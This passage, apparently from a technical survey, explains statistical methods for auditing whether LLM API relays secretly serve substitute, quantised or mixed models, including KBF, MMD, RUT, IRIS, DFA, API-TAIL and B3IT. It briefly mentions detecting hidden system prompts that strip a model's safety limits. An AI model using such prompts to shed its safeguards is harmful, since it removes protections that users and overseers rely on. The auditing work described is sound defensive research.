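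To build a set of questions, the auditor has the claimed model propose numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy. Software turns each fact into a question and asks the model once at temperature zero and twice at 0.7. It keeps the question only if all three answers agree. It usually also discards questions if a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gives the same answer.

Both filters improve detection. Fang and colleagues tested them with 100 random sets of 200 questions. With the agreement filter, 99 of GPT-5.4's sets exposed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a substitute, compared with 49 without the filter. Removing the cheap-model filter reduced the number of sets that detected DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of Sonnet from 95 to 38.

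The auditor then asks the claimed model every question again and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. From this count she calculates p₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on its normal rate of disagreement. Finally she puts the questions to the suspect endpoint. If k of its n usable answers disagree with the stored ones, the p-value is

$$\Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

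and she flags the endpoint if this is below 0.05. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 681 questions and contradicted itself on 4.3% of them. That gives a bound of about 6.4%, so an endpoint that claims to be Opus fails at around 55 disagreements, or 8%. The formula treats answers as independent, which is only an approximation because the auditor sends up to ten questions in one request.

### What the 155 detections leave out

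Fang and colleagues tested 16 models from eight families, using each one as the claimed model and each of the others in turn as the substitute. KBF detected all 155 "economically relevant" substitutions and flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the claimed model.

Models are grouped into three price tiers, and a substitution is economically relevant if the substitute is in the same tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. This excludes 85 pairs in which the substitute comes from a more expensive tier. KBF detected 72 of those and missed 13, for a total of 227 out of 240 pairs. In ten of the 13 misses, the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano, a budget model. Stronger models have most of the same knowledge, so their answers differed from its stored answers only about 17% to 21% of the time. GPT-4.1-nano's answers, however, differed from the flagship models' answers 72% to 79% of the time.

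Excluding such swaps is reasonable for a study of fraud. But they seem to happen, as with four of the failed shadow-API endpoints described earlier, and a customer who needs repeatable results would want to know about them too.

The method raised no false alarms in 16 trials, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). In September 2026 the researchers built new question sets for 28 models, 13 of them newly released, and again had no false alarms. Together, the two runs lower the upper limit to about 7%.

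KBF does not detect quantisation. Fang and colleagues tested it on nine quantised endpoints of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all nine passed. A more sensitive test, which compares answers question by question, flagged three of the five GLM endpoints and one of the four DeepSeek endpoints. The researchers consider the nine passes a strength because they only want to check whether the endpoint serves the right model. They did not report a test on fine-tuned copies.

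The stored answers also go out of date. All 16 models still matched them after seven weeks, but two no longer did at week nine. After six months, disagreement with the stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5% for one of the 11 models retested, GLM-5. An auditor who sees such a jump at a relay has to repeat the questions at the official API, since the developer may have updated the model.

Once the questions existed, an audit cost $0.24 for Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Building question sets for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. Fang and colleagues used KBF on 11 relay platforms and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of those were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. The cheap version failed on five of them, and the expensive version failed on one.

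### Comparing whole replies

Checking one-word answers and facts tests a small part of what a model does. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a broader check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor takes ordinary prompts, samples several replies to each from both the API and a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution.

This requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of texts. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of any two replies. If x and x′ are separate replies from the trusted distribution P, and y and y′ are separate replies from the API's distribution Q, then

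$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

It is the average similarity within the first set plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the sets come from the same distribution, replies are as similar across sets as within them, so the result is zero.

The simplest kernel gives 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. With the invented colours, two answers from the claimed model match 43.5% of the time, two from the substitute 53.5%, and one from each 45.5%. The squared MMD is therefore 0.435 + 0.535 − 2 × 0.455 = 0.06. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kernel to agents. It records which of several equivalent tools a model calls, and enough samples will reveal any difference in those choices.

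Long replies almost never match exactly, so this kernel would need an enormous number of them. *Model Equality Testing* instead uses a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{x_i = x'_i\}$$

where L is the maximum length. The auditor gets a p-value by shuffling the replies between the two sets, as described earlier. The reference can be the output of any trusted copy, with no need for weights or token probabilities. Bruckner reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models.

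The Hamming kernel is sensitive to trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B on their own machine with the same model on Hugging Face's inference service, using ten replies to each of ten prompts. The MMD test flagged the service in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted the rest of the text by one character. With the space restored, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

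The test can also miss real changes. When Cai and colleagues applied it to quantised copies of smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate at which it would flag endpoints serving the original model by chance. They also found a large MMD between copies of the same model at reputable hosts. A provider's software can therefore affect the result more than quantisation does.

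### Ranking a reply against a local copy

If the developer publishes the weights, the auditor can run the model herself and generate as many reference replies as she likes. Zhu and colleagues do this in their rank-based uniformity test (RUT). They send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once and generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own machine.

They give every reply a score based on how predictable it is. At each position in the reply, the local model ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the researchers note the rank of the token that appears there. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply with many unlikely tokens scores high. They then find where the API's reply falls among the m local replies to the same prompt:

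$$r = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{\text{local scores below the API's}\} + U \cdot \#\{\text{local scores equal to it}\}\Big)$$

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's reply scores higher than 93 of the 100 local ones, with no ties, r is 0.93.

If the API is serving the same model with the same settings, its reply is just one more sample, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model produces replies that are consistently too predictable, too unpredictable or too average, and the values of r bunch together. RUT measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. It sorts the n values from the smallest, r₁, to the largest, rₙ, and adds up their squared distances from an even spacing:

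$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

RUT uses each prompt only once, so all its queries can be varied, natural requests. But it works only for open-weight models, and the auditor needs hardware that can run them. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the test uses the local model's token probabilities but does not require the auditor and the API provider to share a random seed.

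Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. They simulated providers that send anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1 and a useless one about 0.05. On 4-bit copies, RUT scored 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B (against 0.21 for the MMD test), 0.59 for Mistral-7B (against 0.50) and 0.64 for Llama-3.2-3B (against 0.63). On 8-bit copies, RUT scored 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, no better than chance, and 0.13 for Llama. Failing to detect 8-bit copies may not matter to many customers, since 8-bit storage often has little effect on quality.

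RUT did better on larger changes. It detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety limits. When the researchers ran the true model on a different type of processor, RUT wrongly flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly above the intended 5%. The MMD test wrongly flagged it in 8% to 14%.

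### When an honest provider changes the settings

A relay may serve the right model but set its own system prompt or temperature. Fang and colleagues compared several tests on endpoints that served the claimed model under six such configurations, including a customer-support prompt and a medical one. They did not include RUT, which needs the model's weights.

| Test | Honest endpoints flagged, same settings | Honest endpoints flagged, altered settings | Substitutes detected, altered settings |
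|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

Fang and colleagues developed KBF and adapted the other tests themselves, so the other tests might do better in an independent comparison. The 29 flags from Model Equality Testing are false only for a customer who doesn't mind altered settings, since a new system prompt does change the distribution of replies.

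Parikh cites results from *AgentProv* in which Model Equality Testing rejected honest models 67% of the time, and RUT rejected them 53% of the time, when the provider had added a system prompt. A scan in the same study found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter did not use the model's official message format, and some of those had added a system prompt. An auditor who used either test across OpenRouter would probably accuse many providers that serve the right weights.

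### What a pass establishes

A pass is stronger evidence against some substitutes than others. At Bruckner's equal error rate of 7.3%, an honest endpoint passes 92.7% of the time and a substitute 7.3% of the time, so a pass is about 13 times as likely from an honest endpoint. An auditor who thought substitution was 10% likely before the test would think it just under 1% likely after a pass. But the 7.3% rate is an average over mostly dissimilar models. If she suspects an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, a pass on RUT should barely change her mind, because the copy passes about as often as the original.

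A model with different weights will also pass if it gives the same answers as the claimed one. The nine quantised endpoints passed KBF this way.

A pass shows only that the answers to the test questions were consistent with the claimed model when the auditor asked them. Most of these tests use short, fresh conversations, and Tian found that a long history can change a model's answers even when the provider hasn't swapped the model. A provider might also send some requests to another model, or recognise the test questions and treat them differently.

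## How many checks does it take to catch a switch?

A provider that uses a substitute model for only part of a session gives an auditor fewer chances to detect it. The provider may hand off the session to the substitute at an unknown turn, or use mixed routing, where every request has the same chance of going to the substitute. We assume for now that the server cannot tell a probe from an ordinary request.

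### The chance that a check reaches the substitute

Let e be the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. Each check is a single request, and it exposes the substitute with probability d if the substitute answers it. A check succeeds only if both things happen, so it fails with probability 1 − ed. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of k checks succeeds is

$$1-(1-ed)^k$$

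With e = 10% and d = 50%, each check succeeds 5% of the time, so the auditor needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of at least one success. If e is 5%, she needs 119.

The same formula covers a handoff if the auditor spreads her checks at random over the session and e is the share of the session that comes after the handoff. With d = 50% again, ten checks catch a handoff 94% of the time if it happens halfway through the session, but 40% of the time if it affects only the last tenth. Late turns have the most input tokens, so a late handoff can still save the provider a lot of money.

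Checks should happen at random times because a fixed schedule can miss the substitute every time. Suppose the substitute answers turns 51 to 60 of a 100-turn session. Checks at turns 25, 50, 75 and 100 all miss it, while four checks at random turns have a 35% chance of catching it at least once. An operator who knows that customers usually check at the start of a session can wait until later to switch models. Fixed checks can also miss switches that an honest operator makes on a schedule. If a provider served a cheaper variant only in the afternoon, a nightly check would always miss it.

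The checks may also not be independent. With Anthropic's sticky routing in August 2025, for example, ten checks inside one session would mostly have reached the same server, making them much better evidence about that session than about the service as a whole. If a provider uses a substitute model for the whole of one session in ten, an auditor who runs all her checks in a single session has at most a 10% chance of detecting the substitution.

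### Repeated checks produce false alarms

The formula doesn't account for false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, 200 checks of an honest session produce ten false alarms on average, and the chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. An auditor who accuses a provider after a single alarm will therefore accuse nearly every provider, honest or not.

One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks, a method called the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the session at 5%, each of the 200 checks may raise one only 0.025% of the time, so a single answer has to be almost conclusive evidence of a switch before a check flags it.

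Counting the alarms is often better. If the substitute answers 10% of requests and a check detects it half the time, the alarm rate rises from the 5% expected from false alarms alone to 9.5%. An auditor who flags a session when at least 16 of 200 checks raise an alarm will wrongly flag 4.4% of honest sessions and catch 80% of those with this mixed routing.

### Keeping a running score

Both remedies require the auditor to fix the number of checks in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, lets her decide after every answer whether to continue. Suppose the claimed model answers "heads" 90% of the time and the substitute 50%. For each answer x, the auditor adds

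$$\ln\frac{P_{substitute}(x)}{P_{claimed}(x)}$$

to a running score. "Heads" subtracts 0.59 and "tails" adds 1.61. If the substitute answers every probe, the score rises by 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.51 per probe. The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. If the auditor flags the server when the score reaches ln 1000, or 6.9, she needs about 14 probes on average.

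Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the auditor concludes that the claimed model is answering. The score falls by 0.37 per probe when the claimed model answers, so it usually reaches a limit of −ln 100, or −4.6, after about 13 probes.

The auditor can check the score as often as she likes. With an ordinary p-value, if she recalculated after every answer and stopped as soon as it fell below 5%, she would eventually flag most honest servers. The score behaves like her money in a series of fair bets against the claimed model. She starts with one dollar and multiplies her money by 5 after "tails" and by 0.56 after "heads". If the claimed model is answering, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 1, so she cannot expect to make a profit. The probability that she ever reaches 1,000 dollars is at most 1 in 1,000, no matter when she decides to stop. Statisticians call tests with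 this property anytime-valid.

A handoff causes a different problem. If the claimed model answers 50 probes before the switch, the score falls to about −18, and the substitute then has to answer about 50 more before the auditor notices. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

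where ℓₙ is the evidence from the latest answer. The auditor does not need to know when the switch happened, and she again needs about 14 probes after it.

But CUSUM gives up the lifetime guarantee, because after each return to zero the score could again reach the limit by chance. With a limit of ln 1000, an honest server triggers a false alarm at most about once every 1,000 probes on average. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 0.1% over a 200-probe session, the auditor can raise the limit to ln 200,000, and detection then takes about 24 probes. If she sends one probe every five turns, she detects the switch about 120 turns after it happens.

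### Why mixed routing is so much harder

If the substitute answers only 10% of requests, the share of "heads" falls from 90% to 86%, and each probe gives the auditor about 0.008 nats of evidence. She needs about 860 probes to reach ln 1000, roughly 60 times as many as after a full switch. If the substitute answers 5% of requests, she needs about 3,300. The evidence per probe shrinks roughly with the square of the substitute's share of requests, because a small change in a common answer is hard to distinguish from chance.

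She also has to design the test to detect mixed routing. If she keeps the scores designed for a full switch, an endpoint that returns "heads" 86% of the time lowers the total by 0.28 per probe on average, so it will usually pass Wald's test.

A probe works better when the substitute often gives an answer that the claimed model almost never gives. Suppose the claimed model gives some answer 0.1% of the time and the substitute gives it 50% of the time. The auditor then needs only about 46 probes if the substitute handles 10% of requests, and about 115 if it handles 5%.

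IRIS, the test based on coin flips and random digits, relies on such answers. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, score each reply by how untypical it is of the claimed model and call a reply that scores above a threshold a "tell". They prove that the required number of queries grows in proportion to 1/e if the substitute often produces tells and the claimed model hardly ever does. If the two models' replies overlap more, the number grows in proportion to 1/e².

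For the median pair of commercial models, IRIS needed about 32 queries when 10% of them went to another model and 64 when 5% did, which fits the 1/e rule. With that many queries, a batch with mixed routing scored higher than an honest batch 95% of the time, but this does not set a false-positive rate. An auditor who flags an endpoint after a single tell has to prove that the claimed model produces tells extremely rarely. With 1,000 reference replies, she can guarantee a 5% false-positive rate for up to 16 queries, and with 10,000 replies, for up to 166.

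In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a more cautious test. They sent 80 queries and compared the share of tells in the replies with the share they had just measured at an honest endpoint. The test caught mixed routing in 30% of audits when the substitute answered 10% of requests, in 67% when it answered 20%, and in 85% when it answered 30%. Removing the substitute from the classifier's training data lowered the last figure only to 78%. The researchers mixed the replies themselves, so these figures don't come from real relays.

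The results also leave out the hardest pairs. Of 272 pairings among 17 models, the researchers set aside 54 in which the substitute produced too few tells. In some, the two models were closely related, such as two Qwen3 models, and in others the claimed model's replies were not distinctive enough. In the remaining 218 pairings, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints 1.7% of the time on average, but 56% in the worst pairing. A stricter calculation reduced that worst rate to 39%.

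IRIS is meant to estimate in advance how many queries an auditor needs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking for a 90% detection rate at a 30% share. IRIS recommended 112 queries on average, and the average detection rate was 73%. Only 18% of the pairings reached the target. The researchers blame the small calibration sets, which had about 33 replies each, so an auditor should collect more than that before trusting the recommended number of queries.

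### Estimating the share

Once an auditor has evidence of mixed routing, she may want to know how much of the traffic went elsewhere. IRIS estimates the share from the rate of tells:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\hat f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

Here f̂ is the rate of tells at the audited endpoint, α the claimed model's rate and q the substitute's rate. If the claimed model produces tells 5% of the time, the substitute 65% and the endpoint 17%, the estimated share is 20%. In the offline trials, the estimate for a typical pairing was off by about 4 percentage points. In three live trials with a true share of 30%, the estimates were 26%, 30% and 43%. An auditor without a sample of the substitute doesn't know q and can only calculate a lower limit on the share.

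Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, estimate the share with a method they call distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA). It has five multiple-choice questions, two in Chinese and three in English, that ask the model to pick an option such as a letter, number or colour. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted endpoint and 50 from the relay, for a total of 250 relay requests. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers to each question, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values:

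$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T$$

Combining the p-values this way can detect a switch even when only one of the five questions reveals it. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005.

Miao and colleagues tested DFA on 16 models, replacing each model completely with each of the others. For the four claimed models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 50 answers per question. Honest endpoints made up only a sixteenth of those trials, so the figure mostly reflects how often DFA detected a replacement. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference cost at most $0.96.

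Under mixed routing, DFA estimates the share of requests sent to the substitute by finding the substitute and share that make the relay's answers most probable. At an even split, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. These trials were simulations that drew answers from the same stored frequencies the auditor used as her reference, so a live relay would probably give worse results. The researchers did not test how often DFA detects a small share.

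### Telling a substitute from a changed setting

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows how the claimed model behaves at this endpoint. If a harmless system prompt lowers the share of "heads" from 90% to 86%, the answers look the same as those from an endpoint that sends 10% of requests to another model. More probes make the problem worse, because the auditor becomes more certain that the difference is real and wrongly concludes that the model was switched.

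DFA can flag the claimed model when only its settings have changed. Miao and colleagues tested 26 such changes. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, in lowercase, in JSON or with equal probability for each option, DFA flagged it in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69% of audits under every minor change, such as a neutral system prompt.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation. They reason that a changed setting shifts all replies a little, while a substitute model adds a few replies that are very unusual for the claimed model. The test sends ordinary prompts and needs only one reply to each. It requires the claimed model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models.

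The auditor runs each reply through her own copy of the model. At each token she compares its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) with the surprisal that the model would expect on average. The reply's score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

where s is the surprisal of the token, H its expected value and σ² its variance. The auditor does not know which temperature the provider uses, so she chooses the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that the replies have in common. She then counts the replies with a score above 3.

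To set the limit, she generates honest replies on her own machine under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. For each configuration, she finds the number of unusual replies that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time, and she uses the highest of these numbers. In the experiments, the limit was between five and eight unusual replies out of 200.

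Mei and colleagues tested for substitution of two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. At 26 honest endpoints on OpenRouter, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then replaced 10% of the replies with a substitute model's. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these mixtures in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

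Detection was weak only when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, Qwen3.6-27B. With short replies from one provider, the detection rate was 33% at 200 requests and 62% at 400. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the rate never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies. The customer may lose little if two releases are this similar, but the provider is still charging for the claimed model when it uses another.

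None of the 26 honest endpoints was known to add a system prompt. When tested on an endpoint that does, API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones. The results also depend on the list of configurations. When the list left out repetition penalties, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests | Honest endpoints flagged | 10% substitution caught |
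|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Replies from the claimed model | 80 | 1.7% on average, 56% at worst | 30% on average, without the hardest pairs |
| DFA | 5,000 reference answers | 250 | Designed for 5% | Not tested |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | 200 | 6.9% at most | 0% to 100%, median 99% |

### Watching one endpoint over time

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare its current outputs with its earlier ones. This doesn't require a trusted copy of the model, and the checks can be extremely cheap. But they won't detect a substitute that the endpoint has served from the first day.

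Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of its top tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The test averages each token's log probability over many requests and measures how far the averages move. In trials on slightly altered copies of five small models, the averages moved more for an altered copy than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The test could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing, which was less accurate.

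Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints this way for more than four months. Hourly checks create many chances for a false alarm, so they set a very high threshold. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed.

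Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed B3IT, which uses only the output text. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two top tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences decide which token wins, so repeating the same prompt gives both answers. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, so only one answer appears.

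To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collects three more from each at every later check. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a switch. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 0.1%. In tests on altered copies of nine small models, B3IT rated an altered copy as more likely to have changed than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. B3IT found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

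Before that survey, the researchers had checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They counted a change as lasting only if it followed at least four stable days and persisted for at least four more. This rule filters out noise, but it would also miss a switch that lasted a single afternoon. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

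### The turns between checks

Even when every check passes, the auditor can only set an upper bound on the share of substituted requests. Suppose she sends 200 checks at random times, each certain to expose the substitute if it answers, and all of them pass. She can then be 95% confident that the substitute answers less than 1.5% of requests. In a session of 1,000 requests, up to about 15 replies could still come from the substitute. If each check detects the substitute only half the time, the bound rises to 3%, or about 30 replies.

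This limit applies to the session as a whole, not to any particular turn. If the substitute answers only one turn out of 1,000, checks at 200 random turns have at most a 20% chance of landing on that turn. Even checking after every turn would not guarantee catching it, because each probe is a separate request and the next turn can still go to the substitute.

An auditor can avoid separate probes by testing the replies the customer uses. API-TAIL could do this, since it works on ordinary requests. But it gives one result for a whole batch and allows five to eight unusual replies in every 200, so it cannot show which model wrote any particular reply.

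## Does a long conversation upset the check?

Most of the tests so far take their reference answers from fresh conversations, but in a long session the earlier turns affect what any model writes next. A substitute that takes over partway through may pick up the claimed model's style and become harder to spot. The claimed model may also drift away from the answers it gives in fresh conversations, which makes an honest relay look as if it had switched models. Tian measured both effects in *Contagious Fingerprints*, a single-author preprint, and designed a test that accounts for the earlier turns.

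### What a late switch saves

In Tian's eight-turn dialogues, the relay switches to a substitute model after the fourth turn, and the last four turns carry 79% of the input tokens. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If the user's messages are short and all replies are equally long, turn t resends the t − 1 earlier replies, so turns five to eight account for 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 22 of the 28 resends, or about 79%.

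At list prices, the handoff cuts the relay's bill by 52% to 61%. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the substitutes, costs a twentieth as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the relay saves almost all the cost of the last four turns. But it still pays full price for the first four, which probably produce about half of the output tokens. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

The real saving may be smaller, because list prices ignore the discounts that developers give on cached input. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, included cache prices when they studied coding agents that switch models partway through fixing real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They switched from an expensive model to a cheap one at seven points, from very early in a run to the median run length. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 cut the average cost of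 a task by 40%, from $0.85 to $0.51. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna cut it by only 13%, from $0.47 to $0.41, even though Luna cost $0.05 when it did the whole task.

The cheap models also did better work after a switch than they did alone. Haiku fixed 54.6% of the bugs alone and 65.6% when it took over from Opus, which fixed 75.8% alone. Luna's success rate rose from 63.6% to 81.0% when it took over from Sol, close to Sol's own 85.8%. Part of the gain came from the earlier conversation. When Ganz and colleagues deleted it but kept the edited files, the success rates after a switch fell to 60.9% for Haiku and 75.4% for Luna. A customer who judges a session by its results may therefore not notice a late switch.

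### A substitute borrows the claimed model's style

Tian tested 13 models. The main claimed models were Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The substitutes were a cheaper model from each developer (Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3 and seven open-weight models. Each dialogue started with a request from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A small model wrote the user's later messages before any of the tested models ran, so those messages could not reveal which model was answering.

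Every main model first completed the dialogues on its own. To simulate a handoff, Tian kept the claimed model's first four replies and had the substitute write the rest. Tian preregistered the main experiments by committing the hypotheses, thresholds and exclusion rules to a file before generating the data. Tian also lists the predictions that failed.

An auditor's simplest option is to run a text classifier on the replies the customer already has. Tian trained a neural classifier to tell 11 of the models apart by their writing. It flags a reply that looks less like the claimed model than about 95% of that model's own replies at the same turn. The table shows the share of replies from substitute models it flagged at turn five.

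| Claimed model → substitute | Substitute's own dialogue | After a handoff | After a handoff, classifier retrained on handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet → Haiku | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Sonnet → DeepSeek | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Sonnet → MiniMax | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| Sol → Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Sol → DeepSeek | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Sol → MiniMax | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The handoff made substitutes for Sonnet much harder to detect, but it had little effect on the detection of two of the three substitutes for Sol. A simpler classifier that counts words and character sequences lost accuracy in all six cases. When DeepSeek was substituted for Sol, this classifier flagged it 83% of the time before the handoff and 43% after.

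Retraining helps most when the auditor already has examples from the same substitute. It didn't help when MiniMax replaced Sonnet, because MiniMax was not one of the 11 models the classifier had learned. It also helped little with Haiku, which is probably the most convenient substitute for a relay selling Sonnet.

### Tracing the effect to style

To find the cause, Tian kept the user's fifth message the same, changed the conversation before it and measured how far the classifier's score moved. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the claimed model wrote the reply. A substitute model's score was 6.5 higher on average when it continued the claimed model's conversation instead of its own, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 2 to 3.

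Restating the claimed model's earlier replies in another model's words reduced this shift by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model restated them. For open-weight substitutes, rewriting the history in the substitute's own style reduced it by 3.6. Neither result proves that the substitute was copying style, because a model might behave more like itself when the history resembles its own writing.

The best evidence comes from a test in which Tian had a third model rewrite the conversation histories in its own style. The substitute's replies then moved toward that third model, and the third model's odds rose about sevenfold. Neither the claimed model nor the substitute wrote these versions, so a model's preference for its own text cannot explain the shift.

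Formatting in the history causes part of the shift. When Tian stripped the markdown (headings, bold text and lists) from the history, the shift fell by 63% for the cheaper models from the same developer but by only 23% for open-weight substitutes. Direct copying plays almost no role, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the history, and masking them left the shift unchanged. The shift was still strong six turns after the handoff, and a weaker version carried over to an unrelated task.

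Some of the rewritten histories had lost content as well as style. Tian and a second annotator checked 100 of them and estimated that 6% to 18% had lost something important. With a stricter filter, the third model's odds rose about threefold rather than sevenfold. A separate attempt to use editing models to rewrite one model's text in another's style failed because the edits drifted toward the editing models' own styles. The size of the shift in real use is also uncertain. When Tian tested four pairs of open-weight models with messages from real users, the shift was in the same direction as with simulated users, but it was about half as large in one pair and less than a third as large in another.

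Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) found that conversation history changes how well a model performs. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, they had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write only the last. Compared with using the second model throughout, this changed the success rate on an instruction-following benchmark by −8 to +13 percentage points. Two numbers per model, measuring how strongly its text influences other models and how easily their text influences it, explained about 70% of the variation.

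In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed users' messages and edited only the model's earlier replies, which also changed its later performance. Replacing those replies with neutral text had almost the same effect whether the new text was short or as long as the original, so a shorter history does not explain the change. These two studies measured task scores rather than fingerprints, but they support Tian's premise that a model's replies depend on who wrote the earlier turns.

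### Honest models drift too

An auditor can avoid borrowed style by asking for random numbers instead of analysing prose. Tian copied each conversation up to turn five and replaced the next message with a request for a coin flip, a digit, an integer or a ten-digit string. With a threshold set in fresh conversations, these probes exposed every substitute, whether it had held the conversation from the start or taken over partway through.

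The same probes also flagged honest models. Tian set the threshold so that about 5% of a model's fresh conversations would fail, then tested nine models on their own long histories. Five failed more than 15% of the time:

| Honest model | Long sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 34% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24% |

Gemma's random choices changed in long conversations. When asked for a random digit, it chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who had only the fresh answers for comparison would have been almost certain that the model had been replaced.

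Tests that compare whole replies did worse. The MMD test, which measures the distance between two sets of replies, rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of trials, compared with 1% to 11% when both sets came from fresh conversations. A test using LLMmap's questions flagged 35% to 100% of honest long sessions, partly because the models' answers began to refer to the earlier conversation.

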